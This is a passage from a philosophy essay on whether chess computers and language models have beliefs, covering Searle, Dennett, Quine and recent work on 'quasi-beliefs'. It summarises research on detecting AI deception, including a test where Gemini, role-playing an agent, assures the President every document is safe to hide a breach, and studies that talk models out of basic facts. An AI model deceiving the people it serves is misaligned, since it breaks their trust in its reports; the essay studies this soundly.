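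The account fits seeing a glass better than believing something. Searle gave the example of his belief that his paternal grandfather spent his whole life in the continental United States. He had never considered the matter until he wrote about it, so nothing about his grandfather's travels had been present to his mind. The woman who falls asleep after 3.Qh5 raises the same difficulty, since she still believes that White's queen is on h5.

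In *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, Kriegel (2003) reconstructs Searle's answer. A belief is always about its object under some aspect. In this position, White's queen is also the piece that White moved last, but believing that the queen is on h5 is different from believing that the piece White moved last is on h5. While the woman sleeps, her belief consists only of a state of her neurons, and Searle thinks that nothing about neurons by themselves can determine which of the two she believes. In his view, that depends on how she would think of the piece if the belief became conscious, so he requires an unconscious belief to be one that could become conscious.

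Whether a state could be conscious depends on what "could" means. In the loosest sense, even an amoeba could be conscious, because the idea involves no contradiction. Kriegel therefore suggests requiring that the laws of psychology allow the state to become conscious. They allow this for the sleeping woman's belief. To apply the requirement to a chess computer, we would have to know whether those laws allow its record of the board to become conscious, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about whether the computer has beliefs.

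Kriegel sympathises with the idea that intentionality depends on consciousness but sees a problem with Searle's argument for it. Something must make the woman's *conscious* thought a thought about the queen rather than about the last piece moved. If it is some natural relation between her brain and the board, that relation might also hold while she sleeps, in which case her belief would not need consciousness to give it an aspect. If it is not a natural relation, accepting Searle's argument means giving up the idea that the natural world includes everything about the mind.

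A defender could instead deny that unconscious states are really about anything. Kriegel considers a fish that detects a whale and flees. There may be no fact about whether its brain state carries information about a whale or about a collection of joined-up whale parts, but that state still explains why the fish flees. Similarly, the sleeping woman might have only a brain state that will produce a belief about the queen when she wakes up. This view is consistent, but it means people lose nearly all their beliefs every night.

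If a sleeping woman's state counts as a belief because anyone interpreting her would describe it as one, then being describable as having beliefs is enough for her to have them while she is asleep. It is hard to see why it should not also be enough for a computer.

### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett agrees that a chess computer has only derived intentionality, but he thinks the same is true of people. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he begins with the device that detects quarters in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a physical state he calls Q, which we could say means "this is a genuine quarter". Some worthless metal discs also put the device into Q, and we say that it has made a mistake. The device counts as a quarter detector that is sometimes wrong, rather than a detector of quarters and discs that is always right, only because of the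 purposes of the people who designed, own and use it.

Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Dennett and Haugeland report that standard vending machines could not tell Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck both from the same stock. A quarter-balboa therefore puts the device into the same physical state as before. Accepting the quarter-balboa now counts as correct, and accepting an American quarter counts as a mistake, though nothing inside the device has changed.

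Dennett says that whether the device, after ten years in the United States, mistakes its first quarter-balboa for a quarter depends on how it came to be in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then detecting them is now its function, and its first response is correct. If it arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, though later ones will mean something once people put it to use. A counter showing all the coins it had accepted in America would not reveal some further fact about what state Q really means.

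Searle could accept all of this, since the device is an artefact and its "mistakes" are a way of speaking. The disagreement begins when Dennett applies the same rules to people. Suppose another planet has schmorses where we have horses, and only a trained biologist with special equipment can tell the two apart. Jones, who has often seen horses, goes there without knowing it and sees a schmorse. He may falsely believe that it is a horse or truly believe that it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents, the realists, hold that there is a fact about which of these he believes, however hard it is to discover, unless the move has confused him so badly that he believes neither. Dennett thinks that if both interpretations fit Jones equally well, there is no such fact.

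Another of his examples involves only one planet. A tribe uses the word "glug" for an explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call that "glug" too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane, but right if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. They know very little chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours one meaning over the other.

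Dennett seems right that no hidden fact settles what "glug" means here. But a realist can accept this and keep most of their view. A cloud has no exact edge, yet it may still be a fact that the cloud is over the valley and not the sea. Similarly, the tribe's thoughts may be indefinite about kinds of gas and still be definitely about something in the marsh that explodes, whatever any interpreter says.

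### Purposes without a designer

The coin machine gets its purpose from its owners, and Dennett argues that people get theirs from natural selection. He imagines someone who builds a robot to protect them while they hibernate for centuries. The robot has to look after itself and set many of its own goals, but its purposes still derive from its builder's. He then borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of people as survival machines for their genes, and concludes that our intentionality, like the robot's, derives from the process that designed us. On this view, a shopping list that someone remembers has no more original intentionality than one on a piece of paper.

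This also answers an argument for original intentionality that Fasching draws from Searle. The marks on a shopping list are about butter because someone interprets them that way. If the shopper's thoughts were about butter only because someone interpreted them that way, those interpretations would need further interpretations, and so on without end. So something must be about butter without anyone interpreting it. Dennett can stop the regress at natural selection, which does not interpret anything.

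But natural selection can't give us intentionality the way French speakers give it to words, because it has no thoughts. Dennett has written that its intentionality is "just as real" as ours. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, remarks that most biologists would be scandalised by the phrase. If Dennett means it loosely, then intentionality came from a process that had none. A realist can accept that and say that original intentionality evolved, as eyesight did.

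Nanay's main objection starts from the premise that if our intentionality derives from natural selection, selection must at least help to explain why we have it. The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that selection does not explain why any individual has the traits it has, because it removes some animals without creating anything in those that remain. Suppose an animal has a daughter and a son. A mutation gives the daughter a useful trait, while the son lacks it and dies young. The daughter survives and passes the trait to a daughter of her own. The granddaughter has the trait because the mutation occurred and she inherited it, and her uncle's death made no difference to that.

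Karen Neander replied that selection can help explain traits when changes build on one another over many generations. Nanay also allows that selection might explain why a trait is present in a population, even if it can't explain why one individual has it, and that this would be enough for Dennett. The objection therefore shows that Dennett's argument relies on a disputed claim in the philosophy of biology, but it does not refute him.

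Nanay also points out that explaining our intentionality by something outside us would not by itself make it derived. This is probably the realists' strongest objection. What produced a thing need not be what it depends on now. The owners of the coin machine can turn a correct response into a mistake by deciding to use the machine for something else. Nobody can do that to the woman at the chessboard. If her opponent decided to use her as a signal for something, she would still believe that his queen was on h5. Dennett could reply that her beliefs depend on a much longer history, which nobody can change by deciding to. Even if so, that is a large difference between her and the machine, and his argument treats them as alike.

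Dennett avoids the impasse by denying that "genuine" intentionality is anything more than what we identify by taking the intentional stance. If he is right, once critics accept that the chess computer passes a strict enough test, there is no further question of whether it *really* has beliefs. The drawback is that the same holds for us, and when two interpretations fit us equally well, we can't find out which is right by introspection.

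### Quine's double standard

Quine was more skeptical of beliefs than Dennett was. In *Word and Object* (1960), he excluded talk of beliefs and desires from strict science because we can't translate it into other terms.

Quine accepted belief-and-desire language in daily life. When we say that a mouse fears there is a cat nearby, he suggested, we imagine ourselves in the mouse's position and put into words the state we imagine. He regarded this as a useful kind of drama. But he thought that someone who wants to describe the ultimate structure of reality should mention only the physical constitution and behaviour of organisms. He recommended this policy, which he called a double standard.

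Part of his reason was that, as Dennett and Haugeland explain, nobody has found an uncontroversial way to state theories about beliefs and desires in standard logic, whereas theories in physics seem to cause no such trouble. Economists who assume rational agents and psychologists who study thinking both rely on the suspect terms. But Dennett and Haugeland observe that the proposed replacements have failed to explain intelligent behaviour, and that the old terms tend to reappear in them. A behaviourist may define a stimulus as what the animal *perceived*, or a response by the effect it *intended*, much as Chisholm kept bringing in further beliefs when he tried to define expectation.

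By Quine's strict standard, a complete description of lightning, the computer or its opponent would leave out beliefs. The premise that something describable as having beliefs lacks genuine intentionality is then true, but only because everything lacks it. There are therefore no genuine cases for a criterion to identify.

The problem returns under the everyday standard, because we still think that lying to a person is different from typing a false position into a chess computer. If talk of the person's beliefs and talk of the computer's are both drama, Quine has to explain why only one seems to matter so much. He might point to differences in behaviour or physical make-up, but there are many, and we would have to decide which ones count.

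Other philosophers have dropped the double standard and denied that anyone has beliefs. Paul Churchland argued in 1981 that belief-and-desire language belongs to an old theory of human behaviour, which could turn out to be as wrong as the theory that demons cause madness. *Revisiting the Intentionality All-Stars* similarly argues that we should take seriously the possibility that we have no thoughts about anything, although Descartes supposed that nobody could doubt that we do.

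Fasching calls such views plainly self-defeating because they are views *about* the world that imply nothing has ever been about anything. A related objection is that nobody can sincerely deny that beliefs exist without believing the denial.

Churchland answered with a parody. People once thought that living things contain a vital spirit. One of them might have argued that anyone who denies this must be wrong, because if the denial were true, the speaker would have no vital spirit, would therefore be dead, and could not say anything meaningful. The argument fails because it assumes that life requires a vital spirit. Churchland thought his critics similarly assume that a meaningful statement requires a belief.

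This is a good reply to the objection about sincere denial, but it only partly answers Fasching's. Biologists who gave up vital spirits could eventually explain what keeps people alive without them. Those who give up aboutness altogether need to explain what makes their own theory a theory of human behaviour rather than a string of noises, and they can't say that it is about human behaviour. The problem is less serious for Quine, because he still called sentences true or false and questioned only the states of mind that people ascribe with them.

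### Gold, whales and weeds

Allen thinks scientists can begin without settling any of this, as people did with gold. Before they understood its atomic structure, people used its colour, density and other surface properties as a rough guide to which samples to compare. He argues that they would have been wrong to define gold by those properties, because anything that shared them would then have been gold by definition, and no later discovery could have corrected the classification.

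Nobody could have known beforehand how this would turn out. Gold might have come in more than one form, as carbon does in diamond and graphite. The category might also have been useless. Chemists abandoned earth, air, fire and water, which had once looked like a promising list of elements.

Allen therefore treats the thermostat differently from Searle, who thinks that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false. For Allen, leaving thermostats out is part of an initial sorting that research may change. People were once just as sure that whales were fish. Allen accepts, however, that some features could be so central that dropping them would change the subject, as happened when physicists took over the ancient Greek word "atom". For intentionality, the most likely such feature is content. A scientist who called states intentional even though they were not about anything would be using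 the old word for something new.

Comparison can also limit which beliefs we ascribe. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg doubted that behaviour is enough to identify them. He gave the example of a man who lights a cigarette because he believes the theory of relativity is false. The man thinks someone has asked him whether the theory is true, and that lighting up is how people say no in the questioner's language. Allen replies that only a creature with certain abilities and experiences could come to believe this about cigarettes, and that we can often find out whether a particular creature has them. We can also test what a dog can tell apart to work out how much of our own idea of a squirrel we may use in describing what the dog believes.

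Knowing what a dog can perceive helps us work out what it believes, once we know that it has beliefs. Knowing what information a chess computer receives only lets us rule beliefs out. A computer that receives only typed moves can't have beliefs about its opponent's face, but that would also be true if it had no beliefs at all.

We have fairly clear samples of intentionality, as we do of gold. Nearly everyone agrees that people have beliefs and that lightning does not. Chemists broadly agreed on which surface properties of gold an account of its structure should explain, but there is no such agreement about intentionality. Fasching would say that any account must explain how things appear to someone, while Dennett would require it to explain successful predictions. If scientists found an internal structure shared by people, mice and chess computers, Dennett might welcome it as explaining what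 beliefs are, but Fasching would say that it had nothing to do with beliefs.

Intentionality may also not depend on internal structure the way gold does. A plant is a weed only if it grows where people don't want it, so dissecting weeds would not reveal what makes them weeds. Similarly, the same state of the coin machine means one thing in the United States and another in Panama. If beliefs depend on history, as Millikan holds, looking inside won't be enough to identify them either. Allen's method allows for this, because scientists can compare histories as well as structures. But since he thinks history may matter to some sciences and not to others, the chess computer might have beliefs for the purpose of predicting its moves and lack them for the purpose of explaining how minds evolved.

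Allen therefore denies that the search must wait until someone supplies a criterion, but he has to accept that it may take a long time and may end with several categories or none. A scientist can reasonably accept that, but it is harder to accept for somebody who has to decide now whether a machine can be deceived or harmed.

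## Language models as a test of the criterion

People who once asked whether a chess computer wants to win now ask much the same question about chatbots. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2023) gives the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", after which "dog" has a probability of more than 99%. Companies make chatbots by training such a model further to write one side of a conversation.

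A chess computer only makes moves, whereas a chatbot also tells people what it thinks and wants. These statements may be worse evidence of beliefs and desires than the moves are, even though they look like better evidence. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI consciousness, points out that language models learn to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. When an animal behaves as if it is in pain, nobody supposes that it learned to do so by copying other animals in pain. But a language model did learn to write "I think" and "I want" by copying, so we would expect it to write these words whether or not it had any beliefs or desires.

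### A new name for Robespierre

One way to deny that language models have beliefs is to compare them with libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend this comparison against the objection that models write new sentences. They imagine a program that swaps the names in sentences at random. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and may be new, but it means something because its words and grammar come from human writers.

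New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but probably nobody had ever called him that, so it can't have got its reference from the training text.

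The made-up name might have got its reference from some other person. The model's makers are one possibility, since a very precise thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought about, and its reading still refers to that temperature because its makers intended it to work that way. Or perhaps the user who asked for the name intended it to refer to whoever fitted the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply that if a random process had produced the same request, the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They find it more promising to say that the name refers because readers take it to. But readers would understand the same words if the wind had blown them into the sand, and those words would refer to nobody.

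Saying that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simpler, and it also helps predict how the model will answer further questions about Starlight. Interpretivists would take this as evidence that the model has intentions, if the explanation is good. For Lederman and Mahowald, a good explanation is roughly one that is simpler than its rivals and makes accurate predictions in a wide enough range of circumstances. For example, a desire for coffee is a far simpler explanation of why someone buys a cup than the biology of their cells, and almost as accurate.

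Lederman and Mahowald argue, without trying to prove interpretivism, that anyone who thinks it might be true should become more confident that language models have intentions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman gives interpretivism a 20% chance. If it is true, the Starlight case raises the probability that the model has intentions from 50% to 80%, and if it is false, the probability stays at 10%. Her overall probability then rises from 18% to 24%. Even if further tests convinced her that every interpretivist should ascribe intentions to the model, it would reach only 28%, because most of her doubt is about interpretivism itself, which more examples of invented names would not resolve.

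DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, reverses the argument, objecting that interpretivism ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems. This is the same argument from false positives that was made about lightning, but it is less secure here because far more people are unsure whether chatbots have mental states than whether lightning does.

Even if the answer about Starlight has to be explained by intentions, we can still ask whose intentions they are. The model may be writing what a person who had secretly renamed Robespierre would probably write. In Block's example of Jones and the two grandmasters, the intentions behind Jones's moves belonged to a real player at the other board, whereas the writer the model imitates is imaginary.

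The hard question is whether imitating a believer well enough amounts to believing. Chandaria and colleagues discuss a similar question about consciousness. To the familiar remark that a simulated hurricane doesn't make anything wet, they reply that a simulated calculator really adds. So we can't use the hurricane example to settle the question until we know whether a mind is more like a hurricane or a calculator. The same is true of belief, and an interpretivist and a follower of Searle will disagree about which of the two it resembles.

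### Talking as if, and having reason to

*Can AI systems have free will?* tries to keep the appeal of Dennett's view without making belief depend on interpretation. Dennett sometimes treats success from the intentional stance as what *makes* something an agent, but the paper treats it only as evidence of agency, especially when we can't adequately explain the thing's behaviour in any other way. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. The paper also compares agency to gravity, which we have reason to believe in because it explains so much.

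The comparison with a licence is weak, because we can check separately whether licensed drivers can drive, but not whether systems that are best explained as agents have beliefs. The comparison with gravity is better, since physicists had no separate way to detect gravity before they used it to explain falling bodies and the orbits of planets. But they could say what gravity added to the explanation. Critics of the intentional stance say that attributing intentions to a language model only gives a convenient summary of what it writes.

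Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned early against taking such summaries literally. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" come naturally when we describe these models, and the better the models imitate human language, the more easily the words mislead us. Shanahan advised people to keep reminding themselves how the systems actually work. This is good advice against careless talk, but it can't show that the talk is false, because a neuroscientist could likewise remind us how human brains work.

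Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, go further and deny that intentional descriptions of language models are evidence of "intentionality as such", which they think needs independent support. They compare seeing a mind in fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. Even grammar encourages seeing a mind, since "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program where a speaker would normally go.

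Our readiness to use belief-and-desire language clearly proves little about genuine intentionality. In the 1960s people ascribed understanding to ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements back into questions. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, notes that users apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions even when they accept that it has no inner life. Macrine's explanation is that, until recently, every fluent conversation partner was a living creature. If so, people would respond to a chatbot this way whatever was going on inside it.

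But belief-and-desire language can be useful as well as tempting. Anyone who expected ELIZA to remember what they had told it and draw conclusions from it would soon have been disappointed, while someone who expects this of a current chatbot will often be right. Freire and colleagues reply that models become less accurate in long conversations, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a thing is really like. This fits what Dennett wrote in 1971 but leaves out his later claim that there is nothing more to having beliefs than the strategy's reliable and extensive success. An interpretivist would therefore say that their description assumes the point in dispute.

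Some of the independent support they ask for may exist. Freire and colleagues describe a model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a record of the board inside it, and when they altered the record, the model's moves changed. So the model was using the record, not just carrying information from which an outsider could work out the position. But a chess computer's record of the board also passes this test, and critics still deny that the computer has beliefs.

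In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet the main conditions that several theories set for representing things. But having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act, and a model might represent a great deal while behaving too haphazardly to have beliefs or desires.

### One model under two prompts

The most natural objection to ascribing beliefs to a chatbot is that it behaves inconsistently. It may tell one user that a claim is true and another that it is false. *Can AI systems have free will?* answers with Levinstein and Herrmann's point that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps it predict what people will write. Whether it has done so is then largely an experimental question.

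Researchers have found it hard to interpret experiments that try to catch AI systems lying. Liars say what they believe to be false, so anyone testing a lie detector on a model needs cases in which they know what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that these cases are scarce, partly because a new prompt can change what a model seems to believe.

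One of their experiments used Gemini, Google's model. Suppose one conversation with Gemini starts with the background instruction "You are Qwen", the name of a rival model, and another starts with "Pretend you are Qwen". When a user asks what it is, Gemini answers in both conversations that it is Qwen. We could say that in the first conversation the model believes it is Qwen and wants to answer honestly, while in the second it believes it is Gemini and wants to keep up the pretence. Both descriptions predict the same answer, but they predict different replies once the user objects.

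After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very difficult to get it to stop saying so, though strong evidence that it couldn't be Qwen sometimes worked. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, or to play far less plausible characters, did not have this effect. The researchers concluded that the first instruction probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Similarly, a patient with amnesia may come to believe he is Mr Brown if a nurse tells him so, whereas an actor playing Mr Brown does not.

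In another test, the instructions cast Gemini as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini began its answer with "I snap to attention" and assured the President that every document was safe. The test's rules would count this as dishonest, but it reads like a scene from a novel. Models given prompts from this test almost always dropped the role when the researchers told them to stop role-playing and describe themselves. Larger and newer models also tended to rate such prompts as unlikely to come from real users.

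The evidence about Qwen is less clear than it looks. The first conversation also fits a third description, in which the model believes it is Gemini and wants to follow its instructions. Smith and colleagues reject this explanation because "Pretend you are Qwen" is an instruction too. But people who have agreed to pretend usually stop when asked, while an employee told to use a certain name with customers may keep using it however often the customers object.

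We can replace one attributed belief with another here because we don't know what the model wants. Smith and colleagues contrast models with animals, which we can usually assume want food, safety or a mate. Dennett's mouse wants the cheese, so we can infer from its path where it thinks the cat is. A chatbot's desires are as uncertain as its beliefs, and all it does is write. If a man says that the ice is safe and then walks around the pond, his actions suggest that he doesn't believe what he said, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements and still have to decide which to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that also act, such as those that write and run software. If one of them reported that a program worked and then kept trying to repair it, its actions would count against its report.

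### Why a new prompt is not a crash

When a chess computer crashes, it stops making moves, so its opponent has nothing left to predict by attributing desires to it. Gemini keeps answering under either instruction, and the intentional stance helps predict its answers under both. The change of prompt raises the question of which beliefs Gemini has, whereas the crash raises the question of whether the chess computer still has any.

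A crash may come from a burnt-out chip, but neither instruction damages Gemini or alters what it learned in training. Its makers can run both conversations at once. If we ascribed one set of beliefs to Gemini as a whole, we would have to say that it both believes and doesn't believe that it is Qwen. We can avoid this contradiction by ascribing beliefs separately for each conversation, but then we need to say what has the beliefs, since the trained network is the same in both.

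The software engineer Benjamin Congdon (2025) gives a closer parallel to the crash in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. A user who has been chatting with a model can tell it to act as a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code. If the user then types an instruction to print the sum of 7 and 5, we can expect "12" without asking what the model thinks or wants, just as we can with Chisholm's cash register. The intentional stance is no longer useful, although nothing has broken and the model is still producing text. The user may be able to resume the conversation with a new message. This is more like the chess computer's opponent switching from the game to a menu than like a power cut, and it gives us no better reason to say that the model has lost its beliefs.

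A conversation can also change a model's answers gradually. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five claims, including that the Earth is round, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 and 2 are 4, without offering evidence against them. In some conversations they got a model to agree that it and the user were friends and that friends trust each other, then said that the capital was Barcelona. In others they got it to say that it had no real knowledge, then asked how it could be sure about the Moon landings. They tested eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. For each claim, some conversations led models to reverse or suspend it, though this took longer with some of the newer models.

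People build so much on beliefs like these that they usually keep them even when they can't answer a clever argument. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five claims don't have this role in the models under the conditions they tested. They leave open whether the models have beliefs at all. But they counted a model as giving way if it suspended judgment. A philosophy student may also admit in a seminar that she can't be certain the Earth is round, yet show that she still believes it when she books a flight. A chatbot that only talks can't show a belief through its actions, so we can't tell from its answers alone whether it has given up the belief or conceded a point in an argument.

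### Quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to discuss these results without first settling whether models have beliefs. A system has a *quasi-belief* that it is raining if we can appropriately interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it is raining. Quasi-desires work similarly. Interpretivists hold that this is what belief is, whereas Chalmers is only defining a new word, so a quasi-belief may or may not be a belief.

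With the new word, researchers can report that an instruction changed Gemini's quasi-beliefs about itself, and both Searle's followers and Dennett's can accept the report. Chalmers argues that we talk to a thread, roughly a series of computing steps joined by the memory of one conversation, and suggests that the thread has the quasi-beliefs. On this view, the two conversations with Gemini are two threads, so the conflict between them is like a disagreement between two people rather than one person contradicting himself.

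The notion of quasi-belief doesn't resolve the impasse, and Chalmers doesn't claim that it does. Congdon quotes his remark that quasi-beliefs are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them about the shape of the apartment. "Quasi-belief" names what belief-and-desire language picks out, and we still have to ask which quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Dennett used the term "Intentional whatnots" for much the same purpose in 1971.

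The definition also depends on what counts as an *appropriate* interpretation. Without some limit, even a frozen chess computer could have the quasi-belief that any move would be fatal. People who set the limit differently will disagree about which systems have quasi-beliefs, though this matters less when nobody claims that the systems have minds.

Congdon objects for a different reason. He doubts that quasi-beliefs are worth describing as psychological states when they reverse as soon as a user tells the model to play a villain. He prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer" rather than believe and desire. But a quasi-belief doesn't have to last to be useful, because to guess what the model will write next, a reader still has to ask what the villain knows and wants. Congdon is more convincing when he insists that we must eventually find out whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

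Chandaria and colleagues briefly discuss quasi-beliefs in their report on AI consciousness. They accept that quasi-beliefs help us predict and explain what a model does, but say that being interpretable in this way can't distinguish a system that really believes something from one that behaves as if it does. They therefore recommend looking at how the system works inside, and have tried to do this systematically for consciousness by combining evidence at five levels, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its surroundings. For current language models, their probability of consciousness ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how they read the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. Looking inside gave them more evidence, but they still needed a theory to decide how much it mattered.

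Replacing "belief" with "quasi-belief" also leaves the practical question open. Someone who tells a chatbot a falsehood may well give it a false quasi-belief. The term lets us describe what happened, but if lying is wrong because it gives someone a false belief, we still don't know whether the user has lied to anyone.
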